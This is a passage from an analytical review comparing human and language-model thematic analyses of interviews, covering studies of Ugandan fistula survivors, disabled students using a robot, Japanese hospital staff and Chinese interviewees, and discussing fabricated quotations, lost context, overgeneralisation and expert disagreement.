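Jeldtoft and Yousef say that different analyses of the same interviews may all be valid, and they use the human analysis only as a point of reference. Jenner and colleagues take the relativist position that an analysis depends on who carries it out, and say they want alternative interpretations more than reproducible ones. On that view, a model that nearly duplicated their findings would be less interesting than one that offered a different interpretation, although the magazine article puts the near-duplication first.

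Some readings are still better than others. The Cincinnati coders judged the 58 codes they rejected to be unsupported or illogical, and no theory of interpretation justifies a code that nothing in the transcript supports. A quote check can test for that support without assuming that one set of themes is correct. Judges have to decide whether a supported theme is also worth having, and the choice of judges clearly affects the result. The Cincinnati coders compared the model's codes with a codebook they had written, and they knew which codes came from the model. The evaluators of the software engineers' interviews did not know which results came from the model, and they had no codebook of their own to defend.

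A fairer test would give judges the model's analysis and several complete human ones without saying who produced each. The judges would then decide which themes the interviews support and which add something they could not have guessed from the interview questions. Jeldtoft and Yousef came closest, with three human coders and blind ratings, but only for codes. They had one human analyst for themes, so they could not tell how much of the gap between 19 themes and 10 was due to the model and how much to that analyst's preference for fine distinctions.

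## Interpreting and writing up participants' experience

A written finding about someone's illness or disability has to tell readers what happened and what it was like for that person. An analysis with sensible codes and themes can still fail to do this, for example by leaving out the circumstances readers need to understand a quotation. Two studies from the second half of 2026 compared human and model analyses of interviews about illness or disability, and both concluded that the model had lost something important. Their printed examples support that conclusion in some places and undermine it in others.

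### Women recovering from fistula surgery

*Efficiency vs Depth in AI-Generated and Human-Synthesized Thematic Analyses* (Pechilis, Getahun and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of analysing interviews with 17 Ugandan women who had had surgery to repair an obstetric fistula. This is a hole that a difficult labour can leave between the vagina and the bladder or rectum, so that urine or faeces leak constantly. About half the women had not finished primary school, and the median household income was around $28 a month. The interviewer spoke to them in local languages such as Luganda, and the analysts worked from English translations.

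For the human analysis, six researchers from Uganda and the United States developed a codebook over three rounds, and four of them did the coding. For the model analysis, the team used GPT-4o through Versa, a secure chat system at the University of California, San Francisco. Madeline Pechilis ran it twice, once asking for its own codes and themes and once supplying the human codebook. Each time, the model analysed every transcript in a separate chat, then condensed its 17 summaries into one account in a new chat, where it no longer had the transcripts.

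The human team had 54 codes and the model had 39. Thirty-five of the model's codes matched human codes in meaning, covering about two-thirds of the human list. The researchers think the model may be reliable for developing codebooks. One of its four codes with no human equivalent was "multiple surgeries", which the team had deliberately left out because the women did not always say which operation they were describing.

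Pechilis and colleagues say that their own codes were more specific than the model's, but the evidence for this is mixed. Two of their example codes, "health information access" and "postrepair symptoms and experiences", are also among the model's three most common codes. The frequencies of the human and model codes aren't comparable, because the team counted passages for the human codes and transcripts for the model's.

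The theme labels differ more clearly. For the experience of living with a fistula, the model's own themes were "physical symptoms" and "emotional impact", which anyone could have written before the interviews began. With the human codebook, it produced "physical symptoms and impact", "emotional distress" and "coping mechanisms". The human themes included "urinary incontinence while sleeping", "wearing a diaper or padding", "negative emotions" and "self-hatred". Readers learn something about the women's lives from most of these, though "negative emotions" is no more informative than "emotional distress". The human themes are still closer to topic summaries than to themes in Braun and Clarke's sense, because none contains a claim. The team added the comparison of labels after seeing the results.

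The quotations are a more serious problem. Half of the eight quotations in the model's first analysis do not appear in the transcripts. One reads, "Emotionally, the respondent faced significant distress and embarrassment due to the fistula", which no participant would say about herself. Of the 11 quotations in the second analysis, two were paraphrases and one came from a different woman. The condensing step is a likely cause, since a model working only from summaries can easily put quotation marks around a sentence from one of them. De Paoli's step-by-step analysis used GPT-4o without this problem, so the procedure probably matters at least as much as the model.

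Some of the accurate quotations were also misleading. One woman recalled people telling her that nobody can operate on a bladder, because it is only a plastic bag, and that she was meant to die. The model's excerpt leaves out her next sentence, "So, I said to myself, why don't I commit suicide and die?" Someone checking only the wording would approve this excerpt, but its readers would learn how cruel people were to her without learning that she had considered suicide.

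The model's account also left out the words "digging" and "jerrycan", which the women used to describe their days and the human analysts kept in quotations. It kept the general idea of physical activity, but "digging" in Uganda usually means working the land, and people carry water in jerrycans. A reader who knows that a woman cannot yet work the land or carry water understands much better what recovery would mean for her. The model removed local detail that had been kept in translation.

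### Fifteen hours and two and a half

The human analysis took about 74 hours, with nine spent on the codebook, 59 on applying the codes to the transcripts and six on writing. The model's first analysis took about two and a half hours, including the time spent on prompts and on copying text in and out of the chats. The model did not apply codes to the transcripts, so Pechilis and colleagues compare its time with the 15 human hours spent on the codebook and the writing, which makes it six times faster. Including the 59 hours of coding would inflate that figure to about 30.

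Even the smaller figure may overstate the model's advantage. The people who wrote the human account in six hours had already spent 59 hours going through the transcripts passage by passage, which is probably how they knew what to explain before each quotation. The model's two and a half hours also don't seem to include correcting the false quotations. On the other hand, the researchers say Versa couldn't apply codes, whereas GPT-4o has applied codebooks in several other studies. A different set-up could have replaced some of the 59 hours too, though with the risks of miscoding that those studies found.

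### Two accounts of the same woman

Pechilis and colleagues print a passage from each analysis that quotes the same participant. In the human version, readers first learn that she is 44 and sometimes misses work when she cannot afford diapers, because the cloths she uses instead smell strongly even just after washing. In the long quotation that follows, she says she has no peace and keeps asking herself why the urine leaks. She also describes drying the same cloths on the line every day, where the neighbours can see them, and drying them unwashed when she has no soap.

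The model's version, from the analysis that used the human codebook, begins with a paragraph describing how the women in general felt "shame, despair, isolation, and loneliness", how many faced ridicule and rejection, and how marriages often broke down. Her words come afterwards, as one item in a list. She worries when new neighbours come and when she sees people who know her. After an ellipsis, the quotation continues, "Whoever passes smells them. So, you feel your heart is tired."

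The ellipsis replaces the words about the cloths and the soap. Without them, "them" can only refer to the people who know her, so the quotation reads as if passers-by smell her acquaintances. A reader could guess that the smell has something to do with the fistula, but not that the woman's distress depends partly on whether she can afford soap.

The human account connects her lack of money to the cloths, the cloths to the smell, and the smell to her missed work and her worry about the neighbours. Someone planning a recovery programme could act on this by supplying pads or soap. The model's account provides different context by including other women who lost husbands or faced rejection at work, which a reader could not learn from one woman's description of her washing line.

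The general paragraph also changes how her words read. It says that communities stigmatised and ridiculed many of the women, so her quotation looks like an example of this. But in the words that both versions draw on, she worries about what her neighbours will notice, and none of them says anything to her. The quotation is evidence that she dreaded discovery, not that she was mocked.

The comparison favours the human account in some ways, since it had a whole paragraph for one woman while the model was condensing 17 analyses. The researchers also chose this pair to illustrate their criteria for "narrative depth", which reward full quotations and explanation, so it does not show how common the fault was. A person with as little space would also have had to cut something, but would probably have kept the word "cloths".

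### Disabled students and a support robot

Alva Markelius and her colleagues used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations*, a study of human-robot interaction (HRI). The study draws on interviews with 31 disabled university students who had tried a humanoid robot and a smart speaker. Each device directed them to university services in one session and acted as a sounding board for their problems in another. A researcher with expertise in disability and education analyzed the interviews using the six phases of reflexive thematic analysis. The model was given a description of the study and the participants, and followed the same phases.

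Both analyses produced five themes. The researcher's were "fluency of interaction", "effort requirements", "sensitivity to disability needs", "power dynamics" and "social attributes". The model's had longer names, such as "Experiencing Psychological Safety and Reduced Social Burden". The human labels read like headings here, whereas the model's did in the Ugandan study, so short, general labels are not a reliable sign that a model wrote them.

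To compare the analyses without relying on the names, Markelius and colleagues asked whether the two had grouped the same passages together. They used a measure called adjusted mutual information. Mutual information is the amount that knowing a passage's theme in one analysis tells you about its theme in the other. The adjustment removes the overlap that would arise by chance:

AMI = (MI − expected MI) / (larger entropy − expected MI)

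Entropy here is the uncertainty about which theme a passage belongs to. It is highest when there are many themes of equal size. The formula uses the entropy of whichever analysis has more, and it has the same structure and scale as Cohen's kappa.

The scores were 0.231 for themes and 0.225 for subthemes. When the researchers shuffled the model's labels 100,000 times, the shuffled scores clustered around zero, so the observed overlap was well above chance.

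An AMI of 0.23 can mean that well over 23% of passages matched. If each analysis had five themes of equal size, every human theme had one counterpart in the model's set, and the mismatched passages were spread evenly over the other themes, about 60% of passages would fall into the counterpart theme, compared with 20% by chance. The real themes matched less neatly. The model's "Negotiating Risks, Limitations, and Social Concerns" corresponded best with "sensitivity to disability needs", but passages under "power dynamics" were spread across three of the model's themes.

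Markelius and colleagues take that spread as a sign that models struggle with abstract and socially situated ideas. It could also mean that the model divided the interviews differently, for instance by what the robot did, so that questions of control came up under several themes. Again, there was no second human analysis to show what another researcher would have scored.

### Six passages and their codes

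To look for losses of meaning, the researchers then measured the cosine similarity between the human and model codes for each passage and took the three most similar pairs and the three least similar. Markelius rated the model's six codes from these pairs as low, medium or high on how well they interpreted the passage, how faithful they were to the participant, and how much they risked bias or marginalisation.

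| What the student said | Researcher's code | Model's code |
|---|---|---|
| Worries that robots may carry sexism, racism and ableism | Concern over ableism and other biases | Concern about AI bias and discrimination |
| Found the robot's hand gestures lifelike and nice | Body language | Lifelike gestures positively noticed |
| Found its hand movements overwhelming, as "someone who has anxiety" | Anxiety could be exacerbated | Excessive hand movement overwhelming for anxious users |
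| Felt it listened, but would like it to "actually help", perhaps with an essay | Sense of being listened to | Robot useful for practical tasks like emailing |
| Took time over a question because the robot seemed lifelike, but could not continue | Lifelike | Robot interrupts before user finishes speaking |
| Found it encouraging and somewhat soothing, and liked how it broke down the options | Breaks it down | Robot's encouraging tone soothes anxiety |

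The ableism example is the paper's best-known claim and a fairly strong one. Ableism is prejudice against disabled people, and the student named it in a study about disability. The model had a description of that study and still replaced the word with "discrimination", so a researcher searching the codes for ableism would miss this student. Markelius and colleagues call the change "semantic sanitisation". The example also shows a weakness in similarity scores, because this pair scored 0.639, the highest of any pair.

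But the human code is also selective. The student listed sexism, racism and ableism, and the researcher named only ableism and grouped the others as "other biases". That suits a study of disability, but it emphasizes ableism more than the student's sentence does. The model's code names none of the three, so it gives them equal emphasis. A longer code could have included all three.

In the anxiety example, the researchers object that the model turned one person's disclosure into a claim about a population. The plural "anxious users" does do this, and a careless report could then claim that anxious users dislike hand gestures, based on one student. But the student's own phrase, "for someone who has anxiety", is already partly a general remark. The human code drops the first person too, and it also changes something that happened into something that "could" happen and leaves out the hands. On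 balance, a designer would learn more about what went wrong from the model's code.

The three least similar pairs are even harder to blame on the model alone. According to Markelius and colleagues, the essay passage is mainly about being listened to, and the model erased this by coding it as usefulness. The student did say that the robot listened, but "actually help me" suggests that listening was not enough and that practical help mattered at least as much. The model's code is wrong in other ways, since the student mentioned an essay, not emails, and was describing a wish. A good code would record that the student wanted practical help as well as a listener.

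For the interrupted question, the researchers say that the model picked out one conspicuous element and missed the overall meaning. That criticism applies at least as well to the human code, "Lifelike", which is a single word from the passage. The student seems to be saying that the lifelike robot led them to expect an ordinary conversation, in which they could take their time, but then cut them off, and each code covers only half of this. The criticism also applies to the last passage, where "Breaks it down" comes almost directly from the student's final phrase.

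None of this proves that the researcher's analysis was poor. Short codes can work as reminders to someone who has read every interview, and they may have made more sense alongside her other notes. But Markelius rated only the model's codes. If she had applied the same criteria to the researcher's codes, she would have had to consider whether "Body language" and "Lifelike" were also descriptive. Six passages from the two extremes of similarity also cannot support the paper's description of the differences as "systematic", since choosing the least similar pairs guarantees large disagreements.

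### Raters who knew the source

In both studies, the people judging the output knew which analysis came from the model. Pechilis had worked on the human analysis, run the model and made the first comparison. Two colleagues who had led and supervised the codebook reviewed her judgements and agreed with all of them. The team acknowledges that knowing the source may have influenced the more interpretive judgements.

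Being told who wrote a text can considerably change how people evaluate it. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a literary style, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in translation, and one by GPT-4. People chose GPT-4's passage 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when they were swapped. The effect may be smaller for interview analysis, where some judgments, such as whether a quotation exists, depend less on taste. But ratings of "narrative depth" seem susceptible to it.

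Hiding whether a person or a model wrote a text may not prevent biased ratings if raters guess. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 readers with machine learning expertise could not reliably tell which research abstracts a model had written, but their guesses affected how clear and credible they found the abstracts.

Blind comparisons suggest that some of the shortfall with GPT-4o is real. In Liu and colleagues' study of teachers' messages, a specialist who didn't know the source of the codes preferred GPT-4o's to a human's in only 39.8% of decided pairs. Claude Opus 4.8's codes were preferred in 58.8%, which is not far enough from 50% to rule out chance. These comparisons tested codebook work on short messages, so they provide little evidence of how well a model writes up a person's experience.

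Moskalewicz, Sterna and colleagues (2025) ran a closer test in *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder*. They had interviewed 24 hospital patients in Poland about their life stories, producing about 150,000 words of transcript. The patients had borderline personality disorder, which often involves an unstable sense of self, and the human analysis had looked for meanings they did not state. Three models then analysed the same interviews after being told to imitate one of the researchers and given the team's earlier work as background. Four experts scored each analysis on eight criteria, including richness and grounding in the data. Two of them had written the human analysis, while the other two had read all the transcripts and did not know that AI was involved.

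| Analysis | Mean score out of 5 | Themes | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 4.56 | 12 | 2,031 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.21 | 7 | 681 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 3.68 | 11 | 412 |
| GPT-4o | 2.65 | 5 | 220 |

The difference between the human analysis and Gemini's was not statistically significant, but with four raters the study could easily have missed a real difference. The scores also combine ratings from the blinded experts with those from the two raters who were judging their own work. GPT-4o came last again, but its analysis was only 220 words, about a ninth as long as the human one, which makes richness harder to achieve.

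The experts rated Gemini's analysis highly even though it covered only five of the 12 human themes, so they evidently did not need it to resemble the original. Each model also contributed one theme that the original researchers had missed and that they found insightful after checking it against the interviews. Claude's was about patients experiencing emotion as a physical force. These results make it hard to argue that models can only summarise what people say about painful experiences, but the results depended on much more preparation than most researchers would give a chatbot.

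### Paraphrase and prominent words

When a model's analysis lacks depth, the reasons may vary. Researchers most often mention that the model paraphrases instead of interpreting, so a code repeats what the participant said in tidier words. For the invented patient leaving hospital, the code "had no questions for the nurse" would be a paraphrase.

The low marks for implied meaning in the study by Martinez Montes and colleagues fit this description, although their prompt asked for semantic codes. In the interviews with healthcare workers that Parkington and colleagues analysed, GPT-4o's themes were general and about systems, while the human themes described particular emotions and connected them to circumstances such as the COVID-19 pandemic. Hill and colleagues also saw a tendency towards general themes about systems in their focus group.

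*Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (Parfenova, Marfurt and colleagues, 2025) compared three expert coders with six small open models on 15 sentences of varying difficulty. The experts did well on the complex sentences and worse on the simple ones, while the models did the opposite. A simple sentence often needs only a restatement, and an experienced coder may look for more than is there. The test was small and the models are now old, but the results suggest that paraphrasing can help or harm depending on the passage.

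Explanations for why models paraphrase are still mostly conjecture. The prompts may be partly responsible, since Pechilis asked for codes and excerpts without mentioning implied meaning. Parkington and colleagues varied the guidance by giving GPT-4o access to Braun and Clarke's method. The model produced similar codes and still chose poor excerpts, so describing the method does not seem to be enough. To test the effect of prompts directly, researchers could give one model the same interviews with and without a request to identify what participants left unsaid, then have blinded readers judge both analyses.

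Models may also seize on a prominent word, as some seemed to do with the refugees' accounts. Markelius and colleagues explain several of their examples this way. However, models do not seem to rely only on emotional vocabulary to recognise feelings. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) tested this with clinical descriptions that contained almost no emotional keywords. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, detected emotion with scores of 0.93 to 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

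A model can therefore detect a feeling that nobody names. But it may not use that information when it writes a code, and could still base the label mostly on a prominent word. Researchers could test this by rewording a passage to remove the prominent word without changing the meaning, but neither of the two interview studies did so.

### From one person to people in general

Researchers have tested overgeneralisation much more thoroughly, though on scientific papers rather than interviews. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes that widen a claim: dropping the quantity, so that a result about some patients becomes one about patients in general; moving a finding from the past tense to the present; and turning a finding into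 a recommendation.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad claim of this kind. When ChatGPT-4o summarised them, 65 of its summaries contained such a claim after a plain request, and 80 did when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies. Across the models tested with different prompts, asking for accuracy made broad claims more likely. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 reduced the odds of a broad claim by 76%. The Claude models overgeneralised least. When Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries of full articles, the models' odds of making a broad claim were nearly five times those of expert human writers.

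The step from a student "who has anxiety" to "anxious users" looks like the first of these changes. It is reasonable to expect the same tendency in summaries of interviews, where one participant's account supports a general claim even less than a trial does. But nobody has shown that a lower temperature would have changed the code "anxious users", and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is newer than any model in the test. The experiment also shows which settings make the problem better or worse, but not why models have the tendency.

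### Summaries of summaries

Even a single summary can leave out the most important event in someone's life. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) had three small open models summarise parts of Americans' life-story interviews. Three psychology researchers read eight of the interviews in full and commented on the summaries. All the summaries of one interview left out a brother's death, and another summary reported a father's murder as a plain fact. One woman's summary did not mention the childhood sexual abuse she had talked about in depth. A man talked about doing well at school before family problems and addiction, but his summary described his whole life as revolving around addiction.

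Subbiah and colleagues suggest that safety training, which teaches models to be careful with disturbing subjects, may explain the missing abuse. It might also explain the missing sentence about suicide from the Ugandan woman, but both explanations are guesses. Safety training would not obviously remove a brother's death, and the Ugandan excerpt did include people telling a woman that she was meant to die. Comparing one model before and after safety training would test this fairly directly.

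Each further summary gives a model another chance to drop or alter something. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) tested this by having models repeatedly rephrase 30 news articles, with instructions to preserve the full meaning. Both the wording and the meaning drifted rapidly from the originals, and the drift was worse when several models took turns. But some chains ran past 100 rounds, while the fistula analysis went through only two or three.

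Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, studied a task closer to that analysis. They had Llama 3.1 summarise each section of long legal and narrative texts, then merge the summaries. Merging can amplify invented content, but the results improved when the model also received relevant passages from the source.

This supports the idea that condensing 17 summaries without the transcripts contributed to the false quotations in the Ugandan study, but does not establish it. Pechilis and colleagues did not save and compare the same quotations at every stage, or run a version in which the last chat could consult the interviews, which would be easy to build. If the model kept the woman's mention of cloths and soap when it had her transcript, the procedure caused the omission. If it still cut them, a researcher would have to choose the quotation.

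## Cultural meaning and passages on which experts disagree

Understanding what people say in interviews sometimes requires local knowledge that an outside reader may lack. GPT-4o left "digging" and "jerrycan" out of its account of the Ugandan women, for example, while a team that included Ugandan researchers kept both words. Even experts on a culture disagree about what people in it mean, so it is hard to measure how often models miss such meanings.

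### Sacred moments in Japanese hospitals

*Evaluating ChatGPT in Qualitative Thematic Analysis With Human Researchers* (Sakaguchi, Sakama and Watari, 2025) compared ChatGPT's analysis of 30 Japanese interviews with a human's. The interviews were about "sacred moments", experiences of deep connection between patients and the people who care for them. They lasted about 25 minutes each and took place at a community hospital in Tokyo and a rural university hospital. The researchers gave ChatGPT one transcript at a time and asked it to act as an experienced qualitative researcher and analyse the transcript thematically. They repeated this three times, then asked it to use two other methods, grounded theory and a five-step framework analysis. Reiko Sakama analysed the transcripts without seeing ChatGPT's results.

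The study reports agreement above 80% on descriptive themes but about 30% on two themes it treats as culturally specific, "fate" and "difficult to answer, no experience of sacred moments". For some of the themes, the table shows how many of the 30 interviews ChatGPT found each one in.

| Theme | Three general analyses | Grounded theory | Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal experiences of sacred moments | 28, 30, 28 | 22 | 25 |
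| Building relationships | 26, 26, 28 | 26 | 25 |
| Shared time | 4, 3, 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Elements needed to build trust | 2, 3, 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Difficult to answer, no experience | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fate | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

ChatGPT left out the theme of "fate" rather than misreading it. The researchers illustrate the theme with the statement, "No matter how much we try, some things are determined by fate." This statement is direct, so the subtlety of Japanese probably doesn't explain the omission. More likely, people mentioned fate briefly while talking about something else, and a model looking for the main themes of one interview passed over it. Sakama could connect such remarks across interviews. ChatGPT also found "shared time" and "elements needed to build trust" in only a few interviews, and neither idea is specific to Japanese culture.

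The percentages are also less exact than they appear. Sakama did not record which interviews contained each theme, so Sakaguchi and colleagues could not calculate kappa. They say they compared relative frequencies but report only ChatGPT's. If only one or two participants said they had never had a sacred moment, ChatGPT's count for that theme was right. It is also unclear how agreement on "fate" could be anything but zero if ChatGPT never found it.

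These figures have since been given more weight than they deserve. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research* (Gierbolini-Rivera, Franco Silva and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 studies, and its abstract reports that agreement often exceeds 80% for descriptive themes but drops to about 30% for culturally nuanced ones. The 30% figure comes only from the Japanese study, where it was based on two themes.

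Sakama had also met interviewees, while ChatGPT received no information about the participants, the interviewers or earlier research on sacred moments. The study therefore cannot show whether ChatGPT missed things because it was unable to understand them or because it lacked this information.

### Newer models on other languages and cultures

The paper calls its model both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Both are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a current model. The closest evidence is fairly encouraging about how models handle languages other than English, but most of it comes from tasks in which people had already chosen the categories. In *Introducing HALC* (2025), a reasoning model with English instructions coded political manifestos in several languages, including Spanish and German. Its alpha was 0.73 to 0.75, compared with 0.68 to 0.74 for the original human crowd coders.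 *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores* found that a model rated psychiatric interviews about as well from foreign-language transcripts, mostly Spanish and Korean, as from English ones. In the Dutch newspaper study, however, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the main researcher less than a second person did.

A model that can read a language may still not understand an unfamiliar practice. Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*, tested this understanding with 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. They asked seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, to code features such as a ritual's function, its length and what people did during it. The best average F1 was only 0.41. The best models scored above 0.60 on the ritual's function and on movements such as dancing, which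 ethnographers usually state outright. Scores fell below 0.30 for features that a reader must infer, such as whether participants felt psychological discomfort.

One expert did almost all the reference coding, so nobody knows how a second expert would have scored on those features. However, two people coded six kinds of synchronised behaviour, such as singing and marching together, with an average kappa of 0.57. The models tended to do better on the behaviours that the two people agreed about, although six is a small number to infer a pattern from. Agreement between the models averaged only 0.23, but that figure includes some very small models, one of which marked the behaviour as present nearly every time.

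### Values in Chinese interviews

In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026) chose a task on which they expected experts to differ. They used 12 two-hour interviews, translated into English, with people in China about their hopes, anxieties and family life. Six experts, including anthropologists, economists and investment specialists, judged which values mattered most to each person.

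The values came from the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who grouped values into ten types he thought people recognise everywhere: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. In his theory, people and cultures differ mainly in how they rank these types. The experts' majority vote determined the top three values for each interview. The alpha for their agreement was only 0.389, which would count as unreliable by the usual thresholds.

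Four open models then ranked the values under eight set-ups, each using one of four prompts and either whole or divided transcripts. The first two columns below show how well each model identified the top three values and put them in order. The experts' scores come from comparing each expert with the combined judgement of the others.

| | Top three values (F1, %) | Order of the three (%) | Match with experts' average | Match with experts' disagreement | Typical variation |
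|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 56.6 | 37.1 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.1 | 34.7 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 50.3 | 30.4 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 24.9 | 17.9 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Experts | 58.2 | 52.0 | | | 0.25 |

Qwen was almost as good as an individual expert at identifying the three values, but much worse at ordering them. Three of the models also came close to the experts' average distribution of values. Kostina and colleagues then tested whether the models were uncertain about the same values that divided the experts. They counted a model as uncertain about a value if its answers changed from one set-up to another. The correlations were moderate at best. DeepSeek's answers varied about as much as the experts' did, but largely on different values. Llama's varied much less, which the researchers interpreted as overconfidence.

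All four models assigned "security" far more often than the experts did. Kostina and colleagues suggest this could be a bias from training or a perspective the experts had overlooked. The experts' majority vote can't rule out the second possibility, because the six of them often disagreed. But the agreement between the four models is only weak evidence for it, because they probably learned from similar text.

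The team also combined the models' rankings, three models at a time. Majority voting raised F1 by 9.5 points over the average single model. That average includes DeepSeek's very low score, and adding 9.5 points to it gives about 55, slightly below Qwen alone. Borda count, which gives each value points according to its rank, raised the ordering score to about 41, higher than any single model's but well below the experts' 52. For a researcher who already knows which model is best, combining several would mainly improve the order.

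### What a majority label leaves out

The Chinese study compared uncertainty value by value, without recording which passages caused it. An invented example shows what the same mismatch looks like in a transcript. A factory worker says:

> I put money by every month for my son's flat. He hasn't asked me to. Who would marry a boy without one?

One expert codes this passage as "security", because the father is protecting his son against an uncertain future. The other codes it as "tradition", because the father is doing what families expect of him. A model returns "security" with each of two prompts. The table includes two more passages from the same interview.

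| Passage | Expert A | Expert B | Model, prompt 1 | Model, prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves for his son's flat | Security | Tradition | Security | Security |
| Keeps cash at home in case the factory shuts, as his father did | Security | Security | Security | Tradition |
| Sweeps his grandparents' graves each spring | Tradition | Tradition | Tradition | Tradition |

Both the experts and the model used each label three times, so their distributions are identical. But the experts disagree about the passage on the flat, while the model's answer changes on the passage about the cash. If the researcher reviewed only the passages on which the model changed its answer, she would check the cash and miss the flat.

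Suppose that a third expert sides with the first on the flat and agrees with both on the other two passages. A majority vote then codes the flat as "security" and gives that code the same standing as the one for the cash, on which all three agreed. Readers of the final coding would not know that Expert B had interpreted the flat differently, or why. The model's answer would also count as correct and hers as a mistake, although she may understand the father better than her colleagues do.

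The lost reading could change how someone uses the finding. If the father saves because he fears hard times, a better state pension might lead him to save less. If he saves because his son needs a flat to marry, a better pension would probably make little difference. He may have both motives, in which case each expert is partly right and a single label cannot record both.

### Disagreement as information

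Disagreement among experts is most useful when researchers can tell whether it comes from unclear instructions or from a passage with more than one defensible meaning. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies without discussing them, and gave the same codebooks to 13 models, the newest of which was GPT-5.5. Agreement among the three researchers was low (alpha = 0.27) when they used one codebook to identify texts about an adversary's domestic politics. Alpha rose to 0.64 after they clarified the definitions and added rules for mixed cases, so much of the original disagreement had come from the instructions. Several recent models reached a similar level of agreement with the researchers, but two of the smaller models did worse with the longer codebook.

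The models also tended to disagree about the texts that divided people. In the seven studies with better human agreement, when all three people agreed on a text, the average split among the 13 models was smaller than one dissenting model would produce. When the people disagreed, the split was about what two dissenting models would produce. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that disagreement between models can help researchers find ambiguous texts, and that a model is not necessarily wrong when its label differs from a person's.

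This does not necessarily conflict with the Chinese study, because the two measured different things. Nakamura and colleagues compared many models on a single yes-or-no question about each text, whereas Kostina and colleagues compared each model with itself on ten values in a two-hour interview. The studies also involved different people. Three doctoral students at Harvard with training in political science may overlook the same cultural meanings, and they might agree on a text that would divide a Chinese grandmother and an American economist. The models could therefore match these coders very closely and still miss the disagreements that matter most in cross-cultural work.

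Models also show no disagreement when they all miss the same meaning. ChatGPT's five analyses of the Japanese interviews did not differ on "fate", because all of them missed it. In the study of teachers' messages by Liu and colleagues, 32% of the codes that people had assigned were not applied by any model. Some of those codes may have been wrong, but a researcher who read only the messages on which models disagreed could miss the correct ones.

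Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range when a better codebook cannot remove ambiguity. Suppose that 30 of 100 passages clearly express security, 50 clearly do not, and 20 could be read either way. Counting none of the 20 gives a lower bound of 30%, and counting all of them gives an upper bound of 50%. A majority vote might report 42%, which looks more precise only because it omits the disagreement over the 20 ambiguous passages. The range will be too narrow if nobody recognises the alternative readings. It also suits counting better than interpretation, where the reader needs to know what the two readings are.

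*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses disagreement to decide what to ask an expert. A model then rewrites the codebook, with instructions to take rules only from the expert's answers and to leave open anything the expert did not settle. This restriction is sensible because a model that resolved the question of the flat by itself would turn its own preference for "security" into a rule.

### Adding background, language and local knowledge

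The easiest remedy is to put background material in the prompt, but few studies have tested this directly. Kostina and colleagues added a short profile of each interviewee, which raised the models' average F1 from 46.7 to 49.0 with whole transcripts but lowered it from 47.5 to 45.8 with divided ones. Neither change means much because the study had only 12 interviews. A personal profile also differs from an explanation of local custom, such as what a flat means to a family looking for a wife for their son. Goodall and colleagues included one model that could search the web, and it did no better than the others. That is weak evidence against background material, because the model differed in other ways and might not have found anything relevant.

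Telling a model to answer as a member of a culture is a poor substitute for such material. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) had 588 people, each matched to one of 14 language-country pairings, read a novel's plot summary and write its moral. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five smaller models were prompted to do the same task as native speakers. Human judges preferred the morals from GPT-4o and Gemini, but these morals varied less between languages than the human ones and concentrated on a narrower set of Schwartz's values.

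The differences between people in this study were only partly cultural. People who shared a language wrote morals that were barely more alike than those of people who did not, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Most of the variety came from individuals, and one model playing 14 roles is unlikely to reproduce the variety of 588 people. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) similarly notes that the instruction "You are a native Korean speaker" ignores region, class, age and gender. A retired farmer and a student in Seoul, for example, may not mean the same thing by "fate".

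Working from the original language preserves wording that a translator might change, but its effect seems to depend on the model. In *Reflecting on LLM Support in Reflexive Thematic Analysis*, a model gave worse answers about Norwegian interviews than about English translations of them. A Norwegian summary described a splint in a patient's femur two centimetres from the main artery, whereas an English one described how the team communicated about positioning the patient. The model was small and had learned mostly from English, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, found that the language of a question changes the cultural context a model draws on, and that answers are poorer in languages with less training text. Using the original language might therefore work better for interviews in Japanese than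 for those in Luganda. Even then, the original language alone is not enough, since ChatGPT missed "fate" when it had the original Japanese.

Analysts from the community can supply knowledge that isn't in the transcripts. The available examples show how researchers use this knowledge, but not how much it improves a model's analysis. In *Lived experiences of bipolar disorder and family caregiving in Pakistan*, ChatGPT-4.5 drafted codes from interviews in Urdu written in Roman letters. The lead researcher, a native Urdu speaker who had conducted the interviews, checked and edited the codes. Before using the model, the researcher had read the transcripts repeatedly and listened to the recordings again, which probably made omissions easier to notice.

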